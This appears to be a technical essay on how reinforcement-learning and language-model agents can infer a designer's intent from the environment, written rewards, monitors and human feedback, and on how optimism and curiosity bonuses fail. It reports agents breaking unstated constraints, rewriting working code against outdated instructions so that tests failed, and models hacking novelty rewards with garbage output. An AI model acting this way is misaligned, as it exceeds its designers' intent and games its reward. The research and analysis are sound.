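The environment can contain evidence of intent, but only because people put it there. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state as a choice that people made, in the same framework as the rewards and punishments they give a robot. Learning from that state is an indirect way of observing the designer, and it works only if those people want what the designer wants. It also misses anything people value but did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, an example from Shah and colleagues.

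A robot that cannot see the whole building from where it starts will find more of these traces by exploring, but exploring can also destroy them. If the robot drives across the surface before inspecting it, and its tracks hide any prints, it will find a marked surface whether or not anyone crossed earlier. The probability it assigns to varnish then stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 0.985. A robot should therefore look at a place and record what it sees before it touches anything.

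### People who act while the robot explores

People may also be present during exploration, and the next state then depends on what they do. Let $b$ be a person's action, $\pi_H$ that person's policy, and $E$ the physical response of the environment to both actions. The dynamics are then

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_H(b \mid s, r^*)\; E(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

If the person wants what the designer wants, $r^*$ appears on the right-hand side and the factorisation fails. The agent's own policy still cancels out of Bayes' rule, but the person's does not. Shah and colleagues use the same fact in their derivation, where the person's policy is the only part of a trajectory's probability that depends on the reward.

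If the robot sees one person take the long route, its probability of varnish rises from 0.5 to 0.80. It rises to 0.94 after a second person does so and 0.985 after a third. The robot reached the same figure from the unmarked surface, because that surface was a record of the same three choices. If the first person crosses the surface instead, the probability falls to 0.07. The short route is then worth −5.4, and the robot should take it.

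The agent still cannot learn more about the intended reward than the dynamics contain. But dynamics that include people may contain a lot of information about it. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports evidence that an agent picks up people's preferences while pursuing its own goal if its environment contains at least simulated humans, but not if it contains none. The paper proposes first training an agent on an imperfect reward, then replacing that reward with one based on the preferences the agent has picked up.

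The agent's conclusions still depend on its assumptions about how people's choices reflect their wishes. People may go the long way around because the floor is slippery in leather shoes, or because the coffee machine is on that route. In principle, watching people walk could not distinguish someone who wants to protect the floor from someone who wants it ruined but reliably chooses the option they like least. What the designer accepts from people also differs from what they accept from a robot, since wheels may damage a floor that socks do not.

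### The environment in which the designer tested the reward

A subtler objection comes from inverse reward design, in which the agent reads the written reward $\tilde r$ in light of the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the agent knows that environment. Suppose instead that it is uncertain about the training dynamics, $\tilde T$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\tilde T, r^* \mid \tilde r) \;\propto\; P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde T)\; P(\tilde T)\; P(r^*)$$

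Even if the agent's beliefs about $\tilde T$ and $r^*$ start out independent, the first factor on the right generally makes them dependent once the agent receives its written reward. Learning about the training environment can then change what the agent believes the designer wants. This is an inference from the formula, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not state it.

In the earlier carpet example, the designer picked the written reward that sends the robot across the carpet instead of around it, which made the robot 95% confident that the carpet doesn't matter. Suppose the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that the way around was open during the tests. If it was blocked, both written rewards would have sent the robot across, so the designer's choice between them is no evidence about whether the carpet matters. Allowing for both cases, the robot should be 72% confident that it doesn't.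 Exploring the test building would raise that confidence to 95% if the robot finds the way around open, or lower it to 50% if it finds a brick wall there.

In this example, all the evidence about intent comes from the written reward, and exploration only helps the robot interpret that reward. No matter how well the robot knows the test building, it cannot become more than 95% confident.

The same thing can happen with traces people leave. If the delivery robot discovers that the unfamiliar surface never takes prints, the lack of prints is no longer evidence of varnish, and the robot's probability drops from 0.985 back to 0.5.

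But the formula depends on how the *designer* expected the robot to behave. If the designer wrote the reward from a floor plan that showed an open corridor, the robot should be 95% confident even if the real corridor was bricked up. Its estimate would get worse if it inspected the wall and dropped to 50%. Physical facts matter more if the designer worked by trial and error and watched what the robot did. In either case, test logs and maps are probably a better source than another visit. They may show that the unfamiliar surface was in the test building after all, in which case the robot can learn something from the missing penalty.

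### Uncertainty about means and uncertainty about ends

An agent often knows what the designer wants but not how to achieve it. Exploration can help with this kind of uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty about intent because both can be phrased as "Does the designer want me to use the short route?"

Suppose the designer has told the robot that marking a floor has a reward of −20, and the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its wheels will mark this surface. It can take the short route across the floor once and check for marks. That first crossing has an expected value of −14, compared with −10 for the long route, but it shows the robot which route is better. Half the time the robot can keep using the short route at −4, and otherwise it returns to the long one, so later deliveries average −7. Over three deliveries, testing the short route first has an expected total of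 −28, compared with −30 for always taking the long route, and the advantage grows by 3 with each further delivery.

Now suppose the robot knows that its wheels leave marks but thinks there is a 50% chance that the designer minds them. The first crossing again has an expected value of −14. The robot looks back and sees the marks it expected, so it learns nothing about whether the designer minds them. The short route is still worth −14 and the long one −10, so the crossing lost 4 in expected value compared with taking the long route.

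The value of a route depends on how likely each outcome is and how good it would be for the designer. Exploration can reveal the probabilities. If the designer states a general goal, such as "don't damage the floors", the robot can therefore settle many questions about particular routes by experiment. Some questions about the goal will remain, such as whether a faint scuff counts as damage.

Experiments with language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, offer a rough parallel. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent must not access). Over 20,160 runs, they recorded whether agents completed the intended task and whether the agents obeyed the intended constraints, including unstated ones.

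| Information given | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Both | Tokens used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 |

Missing context mostly makes it harder for agents to carry out the task. Agents without it used far more text, probably in part because they were searching for the right source, and they often failed visibly. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with them, but every finished run broke a constraint. A designer who checked only whether the runs finished would not have noticed. The parallel is imperfect, since agents that lacked context also failed most of the time despite the extra work.

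### Reading what people wrote

The last objection matters most for current systems. A language-model agent explores by opening files, tickets and messages, and what it finds there depends on what the author wanted. Reading can therefore reduce uncertainty about intent, which driving across a floor cannot do. *LHAW* (2026), a study of incomplete instructions, classes a gap as benign if the agent can infer the missing information, for instance by listing a folder's contents.

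Agents recover some unstated requirements this way, but not reliably. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 scenarios on a simulated phone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's earbuds, one each. An agent that checks the audio settings will find that the sound is shifted heavily to one side and needs centering. The best of 16 models met all the requirements in 48.3% of scenarios. The test was hard by design, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. But they also examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the missing information, and one common pattern was that the agent acted without looking around first.

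Results from real software projects are similar. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong et al., 2026) collected 163 bug reports and feature requests, which left an average of 4.5 requirements unstated. One report complained that the program wrongly stripped spaces when importing tab-separated files. The unstated requirement was to leave comma-separated files alone. Agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. Depending on the agent and model, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed mainly because the agent misunderstood the requirements. The researchers identified the unstated requirements partly from the developers' finished changes, so an agent may not have been able to discover all of them beforehand.

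Agents are also better at finding the right messages than at working out the current requirements from them. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Take It From Here*, gave agents the message histories of 44 projects, averaging 181 messages, and asked them to reconstruct the current requirements. GPT-6 Astra found 92% of the relevant messages. Yet no system scored above 0.3 out of 1 on the specific settings of the requirements it had identified, and none produced a fully correct updated set for any of the 312 requests that contained enough information to act on. When a client asked for a battery connector to be moved to the back of a circuit board, Claude Opus 5.5 left the board's eight mounting holes out of the updated requirements, even though it had correctly noted that the board needed them. The agents completed only 5% of the tasks that the researchers could test by running them, but much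 of this failure was due to coding, since giving the agents the correct requirements raised the figure only to 8%.

An agent can't find evidence of intent that nobody has recorded. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 147 requirements that arrive partway through their programming tasks. They judged that 85 took a new direction or depended on information that was unavailable earlier. Only 16 were both predictable and precise enough for an agent to implement early at little risk. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes an agent that confidently submitted well-formed code that failed every test, because it violated an agreement between components that appeared in neither the request nor the source code. Nothing the agent could see suggested that anything was missing. Even when intent is recorded, the record may be hard to use. According to *Does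 Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), developers often scatter a design rule across several review comments and give the reason for it somewhere else.

Text can also be out of date. Suppose the delivery robot finds a "wet varnish" sign. If the surface is varnish, there is a 90% chance of such a sign, and if it is ordinary flooring, there is a 30% chance that an old sign is still hanging there. The sign then raises the probability of varnish from 0.5 to 0.75. If nobody ever takes signs down and the second chance is also 90%, the probability stays at 0.5.

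Coding agents tend to trust such signs too much. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of them. Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

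That sentence worked because it supplied missing information about intent. In these projects the file was deliberately wrong, but a real team might be halfway through a switch to a new convention. The file would then describe the convention the team wants, while the code still followed the old one. The agent would see the same conflict, but the right choice would be to follow the file instead of the code.

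Misleading text can be worse than no text. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which agents chose the better implementation 100% of the time when a written standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time without a standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse option. The paper's own study ran agents 732 times on projects whose instructions had actually gone out of date. Agents used an obsolete test command in 78 of the 80 runs where the instructions included it. They usually recovered and fixed the bug, but none corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would meet the same mistake.

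### A checklist for observations

The following checks help to decide whether an observation bears on intent:

1. If the designer has already stated the end, treat the question as one of fact and consider an experiment.
2. Otherwise, identify the person whose choice produced the observation. If there is none, the observation can matter only through a link between dynamics and intent that the agent already assumes, or by helping it interpret evidence it already has.
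3. Ask whether that person wants what the designer wants on this point, including what a robot may do.
4. Ask whether the person had occasion to show it. A vase that nobody walked past is no evidence, and neither is a missing penalty for a surface that the designer never saw.
5. Check that the trace is current and that the agent did not make or disturb it.
6. Estimate the probability of the observation if the designer minds and if the designer doesn't. If the two are about equal, leave the belief where it was.

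## Check whether an optimism bonus can ever be corrected

Many exploration methods are deliberately optimistic, treating options the agent knows little about as if they were as good as the evidence allows. This does little harm if what the agent observes when it tries an option lets it correct the overestimate.

### How a visit corrects an overestimate

The most common form of optimism is a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. If the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N(s,a)$ times and received an average reward of $\bar r(s,a)$, it plans with

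$$\tilde r(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly it explores. The error of an average shrinks at the same rate, so after four times as many visits both the typical error and the bonus have halved. A good action keeps its high value as the bonus fades. A poor one loses it, and the agent goes elsewhere.

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses this idea in an algorithm with a guarantee. The agent starts with a model in which every action gives the maximum possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where it receives that reward forever. It computes the best plan for this model and follows it. The first time it tries an action, it replaces the imaginary reward with the one it observes. Once it has tried the action often enough to estimate where it leads, it marks the action as known and replaces the imaginary transition with its estimate.

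Over any long enough stretch, the agent either collects nearly the best achievable reward or has a good chance of learning something new. Because the amount it can learn is limited, with high probability it gets close to the best average reward in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and actions. The proof assumes that the agent always knows what payoff it has just received.

Suppose the delivery robot could see the intended reward after each trip. It would assume the best about the unfamiliar surface, value the short route at −4 and drive across. If the surface were ordinary flooring, it would receive −4 and keep using the route. If it were varnish, the robot would receive −24 on that first trip, 14 less than the long route's −10, and would take the long route from then on.

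### What happens without the reward

The robot actually sees only transitions. An optimism bonus can then go wrong in two ways, depending on what the bonus measures.

Some bonuses grow with the agent's uncertainty about the reward. Suppose the robot thinks the short route is equally likely to be worth −4 or −24, so its estimate has a mean of −14 and a standard deviation of 10. If it adds half the standard deviation as a bonus, the short route rises to −9 and beats the long one. The robot crosses but learns nothing about what the designer wants, so the mean and standard deviation stay the same. The bonus therefore never shrinks, and the robot crosses on every later trip, losing 4 in expectation each time.

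Other bonuses depend only on visit counts. Suppose a robot reads its written reward literally, values the short route at −4 and adds a count bonus with $c = 1$. The bonus is 1 on the first crossing and 0.1 on the hundredth. A bonus that small normally means the agent is nearly certain what an action is worth, but the probability of harm is still 1/2. If the surface is varnish, each crossing was worth 14 less than a trip by the long route, a total loss of 1,400. The robot would have taken the short route on the written reward alone, so the bonus did not cause this loss. But its small size could mislead someone into thinking the robot had learned whether crossing does harm.

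A more careful robot, which starts from the average of −14, can still waste crossings because of a count bonus. With $c = 10$, it crosses on its first six trips. On the seventh, the bonus has fallen to 3.8 and the short route is worth −10.2, so the robot goes back to the long one. It would have stopped at the same point whether it was crossing varnish or flooring, because only the choice of $c$ determined the number of crossings.

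R-max has both faults. If the agent never observes a reward, the imaginary maximum stays in its model, but the agent keeps counting transitions and eventually marks the action as known. It then acts as if it had studied the surface thoroughly and found it perfect. If a programmer uses the written reward in place of the missing observations, the robot receives −4 on either surface, which looks like confirmation.

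### The corridor with a button

The monitored Markov decision process, the model in which a supervisor may go home and stop providing rewards, combines an environment with a monitor. The environment is an ordinary MDP with a reward $r^E$. The monitor has its own states, actions and dynamics, and a reward $r^M$ that is often a penalty for switching it on. The agent acts in both at each step. It always sees $r^M$, but whether it sees $r^E$ depends on the monitor's state and the agent's action there. When the agent doesn't see $r^E$, it receives the symbol $\bot$ instead. Its task is to maximize the total of $r^E + r^M$, including the rewards it did not see.

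*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor to show how optimism fails in this model. A small coin lies at the left end and a large one at the right end, and the agent starts one step from the small coin. To see what a coin is worth, the agent must first push a button, which reduces its total reward. If it doesn't push the button, it still receives the coin's reward but doesn't observe it. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can discover this only by pushing it at some point.

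For example, suppose the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, and pushing the button reduces the total reward by 0.2. The large coin is five steps away, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. An optimistic agent initially assumes that both coins are worth 1. Going left then looks worth 0.90 and going right 0.59, and pushing the button first would lower either figure by at least 0.2. So the agent goes left and receives the 0.1 without seeing it. Nothing it observes contradicts its estimate, so it goes left in every later episode. After discounting, it collects 0.09 each time when it could have had 0.59.

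Visible rewards elsewhere don't solve the problem. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

Posterior sampling, a popular alternative to optimism, can fail for a related reason. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it. But under any single hypothesis the coins have definite values, so pushing the button only reduces the agent's reward. The delivery robot has the same problem if it can ask the designer but loses some reward by doing so. The best plan is to take the long route if the surface is varnish and the short route if it is flooring, in either case without asking. Asking is worthwhile only because the robot doesn't know which is true, so a method that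 plans for one possibility at a time will never ask.

### Exploring without relying on rewards

The alternative that Parisi and colleagues propose keeps exploration separate from estimates of reward. At each step $t$, the agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least, which becomes its goal $g$, and computes

$$\frac{\log t}{N_t(g)}$$

If this ratio is above a threshold, the agent heads for the goal; otherwise it takes the action that looks best. With a threshold of 0.01, as in their experiments, an agent at step 10,000 would still be exploring unless it had tried every combination about 920 times.

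To reach its goals quickly, the agent trains on an artificial reward for trying each combination, much as in the method of Jin and colleagues. It can always observe this reward, because it knows where it is and what it has done, so hidden rewards can't mislead its exploration. Pushing the button is one of the things it has to try, so in the corridor it eventually sees both coins with the monitor on and learns that the large one is better.

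Parisi and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from any state to any other, the share of time it spends exploring falls to zero while its visits to every combination grow without limit. The agent then learns the optimal policy if, in addition, every reward is visible under some circumstances and the monitor never shows a false one.

They tested the method in eight small environments, each with fully visible rewards and with five kinds of monitor, over 100 runs. One monitor imposed a penalty of 0.2 for showing the current reward, and another showed rewards only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. With visible rewards and deterministic dynamics, pure optimism did as well as any other method. When positive and negative rewards were randomly hidden half the time, it settled on poor policies. Only the new method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs across all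 the environments and monitors. Its advantage was not significant in River Swim, a task in which a current often pushes the agent back. But in one run of that task with the button, the new method tried every combination at least 374 times in 40,000 steps, while its competitors hardly explored with the monitor on.

The reported scores come from test episodes in which the agent did not explore, so they leave out any reward lost while exploring. For the delivery robot that loss could be large, since this method too would send it across the varnish repeatedly. In the experiments, such visits were worthwhile because the agent could switch on a monitor that showed the true reward.

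### Rewards that the agent can never see

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) call a problem solvable if some policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent cannot distinguish from the true one, and unsolvable if no policy is. They call it hopeless if *every* policy is optimal under one of those functions, for instance because the agent never sees any reward.

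In an unsolvable problem, as Kazemipour and colleagues put it, optimism about the hidden rewards "will never vanish", and the agent keeps trying to see them forever. Their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, makes three changes to the count bonus:

1. The bonus for an environment reward depends on how often the agent has *observed* that reward. Visits that returned $\bot$ do not count.
2. If the agent has never observed a reward, it plans as if that reward had the lowest possible value.
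3. In some episodes, the agent sets its task aside and tries to observe rewards it has not yet seen. Without these episodes, the pessimism would keep it from ever looking.

In the third step, the agent is optimistic about the chance that a reward will appear. After $n$ attempts without one, its estimate of that chance is

$$1 - e^{-b/n}$$

for some constant $b$. With $b = 3$, the estimate is 0.95 after one failed attempt, 0.10 after 30 and 0.01 after 300. Experience can correct this kind of optimism, because the agent always sees whether a reward appeared.

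The algorithm aims for the minimax-optimal policy, the best policy if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent takes the gold, so it misses the treasure if there is one. Likewise, the delivery robot would value the short route at −24 and take the long one.

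With high probability, the agent's policy is within $\epsilon$ of the minimax-optimal one at all but a limited number of steps, of order

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\epsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}\right)$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, including the monitor's, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If a supervisor scores one trip in 20, the bound is 20 times larger than if the supervisor scores them all. A lower bound for a simpler problem shows that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable.

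Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm in a grid with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several cells also worth −10 whose rewards are never revealed. It learned the minimax-optimal policy when the button always revealed the other rewards, and learned it more slowly when the button revealed them only 5% of the time. The older method of Parisi and colleagues kept entering the cells whose rewards were never revealed, because its random initial estimates of those rewards never changed. When the researchers gave the new algorithm a model of the 5% button, it needed about 30% fewer steps. It did significantly better than the older method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about as well on the other five.

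This grid favors pessimism because the hidden cells were as bad as possible. The older method would also have eventually learned to avoid them if it had started with pessimistic estimates.

Two problems remain for an agent that is unsure about its designer's intent. As with reward-free exploration, the guarantee does not limit the damage the robot does while exploring. The algorithm also relies on receiving $\bot$ when a reward is hidden. A written reward returns a number everywhere, so unless someone first marks the unspecified states, the robot would count each −4 as an observation and its pessimism would never apply.

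An agent may also be able to infer a hidden reward from similar states where it has seen the reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling simulated a plant-watering robot that could check its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. When it used a neural network to predict the rewards it did not see, it soon stopped checking and watered the plants correctly. When it treated unseen rewards as zero, it kept checking at every step, presumably because watering a plant seemed worthless unless it saw the reward.

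This kind of inference can also extend rewards to states that only look similar. To address this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling sample $N$ possible reward models and train the agent on its average performance under the $k$ worst of them. Judgements about other glossy floors would help the delivery robot only if the designer cares about the same things on this floor.

### Bonuses in learning from human feedback

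A bonus for uncertainty about the reward makes sense if visiting a state leads to a label. A label is a judgement by the designer, or someone speaking for the designer, of how good a state or behavior is.

An early example is RUNE, which Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. A teacher watches pairs of short clips of a simulated robot arm and picks the better clip in each pair. The agent fits three reward models to these choices. It then learns to maximize the average of their predictions plus a bonus, which is the standard deviation of those predictions times a weight that decays during training. The bonus draws the arm toward behavior on which the models disagree, and clips of that behavior can then be used in later comparisons. As the teacher compares more clips, the models tend to agree more and the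 bonus shrinks. In a window-closing task with 500 comparisons, the bonus raised the final success rate from 86% to 99%.

The evidence is limited because the teacher was a program that compared clips by their true reward and made no mistakes, and because each figure is an average of five runs. In a door-unlocking task with 5,000 comparisons, the success rate rose from 66% to 80% with the bonus, but the standard deviations were about 40 percentage points. Four complete successes and one complete failure would give the 80% figure and its spread, so this result is weak evidence that the bonus helped.

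RUNE can also have the original problem. With a small budget, the comparisons end partway through training. The reward models then stop changing, so their disagreement about any given behavior stays fixed. After that, only the preset decay of the bonus's weight reduces the bonus, and further visits cannot correct it.

Developers of language models use similar methods, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the online version, the language model writes pairs of responses, an annotator picks the better of each pair, and the developers update both the reward model and the language model before the next round. A bonus here is meant to encourage responses that annotators have seldom judged. Every pair gets a label, but two analyses from 2025 found that several existing bonuses failed to produce the intended exploration.

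Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, showed that an algorithm can keep collecting labels on the wrong comparison. Suppose there are three possible responses, a good one worth 1 and two bad ones worth 0. One existing algorithm favors responses whose value is uncertain relative to a baseline, which in this example is the good response. If the first comparison happens to leave out the good response, both bad responses remain uncertain relative to it, so the algorithm keeps comparing them with each other. However many of these labels it collects, they give no information about how either bad response compares with the good one.

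Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 0.16, the model's policy stays well short of the best one for about

$$\tfrac12\, e^{\,r_{\max}/\lambda}$$

rounds. Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed and $\lambda$ is the weight of a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original version. If $r_{\max}$ is 20 times $\lambda$, this comes to about 243 million rounds.

The delivery robot would make the same mistake if it asked the designer to compare two trips across the same surface, because it would not learn from the answers whether it should have gone around.

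To fix this, Li and Yan compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measure uncertainty relative to the previous one. They prove that regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds and avoids the exponential term, but only for a fixed set of responses without prompts.

The other analysis, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025), examined a common formulation of the bonus that includes the penalty for departing from the original model. It found that under the usual version of this penalty, training with the bonus leads to the same set of policies as training without it. Under several other versions, the bonus favors responses that the original model already gives often. Some earlier methods worked in practice because their developers used approximations that departed from the theory.

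Li and colleagues corrected the formula so that the bonus favors rare responses. With one Mistral model, the win rate against the base model rose from 78.4% to 81.0%. A reward model replaced human annotators during training. Making the bonus too large worsened the results.

The algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) observes a new preference in each round and refits its reward estimates to all the preferences so far before computing the next bonus. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the bonuses used in earlier work are hard to estimate accurately when past comparisons cover few kinds of responses, and derives a bonus from the data already collected.

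### Does a judgement from the designer follow the visit?

Anyone adding an optimism bonus should first check whether the agent will receive judgements that can correct it. These judgements have to bear on the choice the agent is unsure about, such as whether to cross the surface or go around. Transitions and numbers that the written reward would have returned anyway do not count as judgements. The bonus should shrink with the number of judgements, $N$, instead of the number of visits, so $N$ is still zero for a robot that has crossed the surface 100 times without hearing from anyone.

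If judgements follow only some visits, the designer can estimate whether the visits are worth making. Suppose an inspector looks at the floor after one crossing in 20, chosen at random, and tells the robot whether crossing is acceptable. The robot needs 20 crossings on average to get a judgement, at an expected loss of 4 per crossing, or 80 in total. It can then choose the right route, which saves an average of 3 per delivery, so it needs 27 more deliveries to make up the loss. With an inspection after every crossing, it would need only two. If nobody ever inspects the floor, the robot can never make up the loss, and the bonus for crossing should be zero.

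## Check what a curiosity objective is curious about

A curiosity objective is a reward that the agent computes for itself from novelty, surprise or learning. The agent either adds it to the written reward or maximizes it alone. A label from the designer can correct an optimistic agent's overestimate of the task reward, but it has nothing to correct in a curiosity objective, which doesn't estimate the task reward. What the agent learns by pursuing a curiosity objective depends on the quantity the objective measures.

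### The quantity behind each objective

The simplest objective is a count bonus, such as $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for a state the agent has already seen $N$ times. Counting fails when nearly every camera image is new, so many researchers use prediction error instead. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe, and its reward grows with the model's error.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) introduced an influential curiosity objective. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent collects. The second network's error is low on familiar observations and high on unfamiliar ones, so it measures novelty. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards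 can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents trained without the game's score still found more than half the rooms. Their scores rose too, because a key that earns points also opens the way to new rooms, but their objective gave them no incentive to keep scoring once this became repetitive.

Rewarding prediction error has a well-known fault, the noisy-TV problem. Nobody can predict static on a television, so an agent can keep earning reward by watching it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that the agent confuses uncertainty that more data would remove with randomness that no data can remove. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests for this with a grid in which half the cells always show the same pattern of 200 pixels and the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. A model can learn the fixed patterns perfectly, but its error on the random ones can't stay below about $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5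 \approx 7.07$. In a variant from *CIG* (2026), the agent has the remote control, so it can refresh the picture and collect reward without limit while ignoring the task. Random network distillation is less exposed to this problem, because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same image.

Another remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning the *decrease* in prediction error, which is zero for static. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, trace how researchers moved from surprise to learning progress, which later work formalized in several ways, including information gain. Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about the dynamics:

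$$\sum_T P(T \mid h')\,\log_2 \frac{P(T \mid h')}{P(T \mid h)}$$

Here $h$ is the history before the observation and $h'$ is the history after it. When the delivery robot knows nothing about its grip on the unfamiliar surface, it can expect to gain 0.28 bits of information from its first crossing. After 18 successes in 20 attempts, it can expect to gain only 0.03 bits from the next crossing.

Empowerment measures an agent's influence instead of its learning. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next $n$ actions and the observation that follows them. If the results of actions are deterministic, this is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about, so a robot at a junction that can reach eight places has 3 bits, and a robot in a dead end that can reach two has 1 bit. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore favors states that leave it more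 outcomes to choose from. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) notes that empowerment doesn't apply directly to language models, because developers train them without environment dynamics.

None of these formulas contains the intended reward. The agent computes each one from its history and its own model, so if fresh varnish and ordinary flooring have the same dynamics, any given policy earns the same expected curiosity reward on both. An agent that maximizes only curiosity will therefore treat them identically.

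### Why novelty leads to unspecified states

This matters more because curiosity tends to send the agent to unspecified states more often than specified ones. A state that was rare in testing is both new to the agent and likely to have escaped the designer's attention.

Suppose the robot crossed a carpet 399 times in the test building, and each crossing had a 1% chance of making the designer think about whether wheels belong on that surface. There is then only about a 2% chance that the designer has never considered the carpet. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ after $N$ crossings, the carpet earns the robot 0.05. A surface that was absent from the building earns 1, which is 20 times as much, even though testing never gave the designer a chance to think about it.

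Such a bonus can override a cautious estimate. The robot values the short route at −14, averaging over varnish and flooring, and the long route at −10. If the long route runs over carpet and the bonus has a weight of 5, the short route totals −9 and the long route −9.75, so the robot crosses the unfamiliar surface. After one crossing, the bonus for the short route falls to 3.5, and the robot returns to the long route. In a building with ten such surfaces, each with the same pair of routes, the robot crosses each surface once, at a total expected loss of 40, and learns nothing about which crossings the designer minded.

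Novel situations and those the designer left unspecified only partly overlap. A designer may write a penalty for stairs that the robot has never seen, or watch it cross a carpet 399 times without thinking about wear. But accidents are often rare too, so a curiosity bonus can reward them. When Burda and colleagues plotted their bonus over one episode of the game, many of the spikes came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The agents also explored more when a "game over" did not cut off their future curiosity rewards, since dying then only meant replaying the opening. That makes sense in a simulator, but a robot that ruins a floor can't undo the damage by starting over.

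### What curiosity bonuses have done to language models

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward then covers correctness and is silent about almost everything else the model can do. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, added a random-network-distillation bonus to this kind of training. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was slightly lower with the bonus for all three models they tested:

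| Model | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 62.2% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 29.6% | 29.2% |

These differences are small, and both versions still beat the original models at mathematics. More relevant here, the bonus pushed scores on general tests of knowledge, logic and instruction following below those of the original models. Punjwani and Goldblum argue that a model could lose most of its knowledge of Wikipedia and still get full reward for its mathematics, so training on that reward would neither reveal nor repair the damage. The measured drops were modest, and their suggestion that longer training would worsen them is speculation.

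They gave the bonus only for correct answers. When they gave it for all answers, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage". *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) also reports that a novelty reward on every token (a word or piece of a word) severely degraded performance, and replaces it with one reward per response. *Count Counts* (2025) warns that giving a bonus too densely leads to aimless exploration. Its method also ignores any Python code that a model writes in a mathematics task without tools, since such code is novel but irrelevant. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, says more generally that every component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

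A bonus can help if it is kept small enough. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) reward a model for responses to which it assigns low probability. They warn that a model could hack this reward by writing strange, wrong answers, and they cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. Their method raised scores on a difficult mathematics competition by about 3 points. Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling this curiosity, because the bonus measures variety in the model's own output and doesn't involve predicting anything about the environment.

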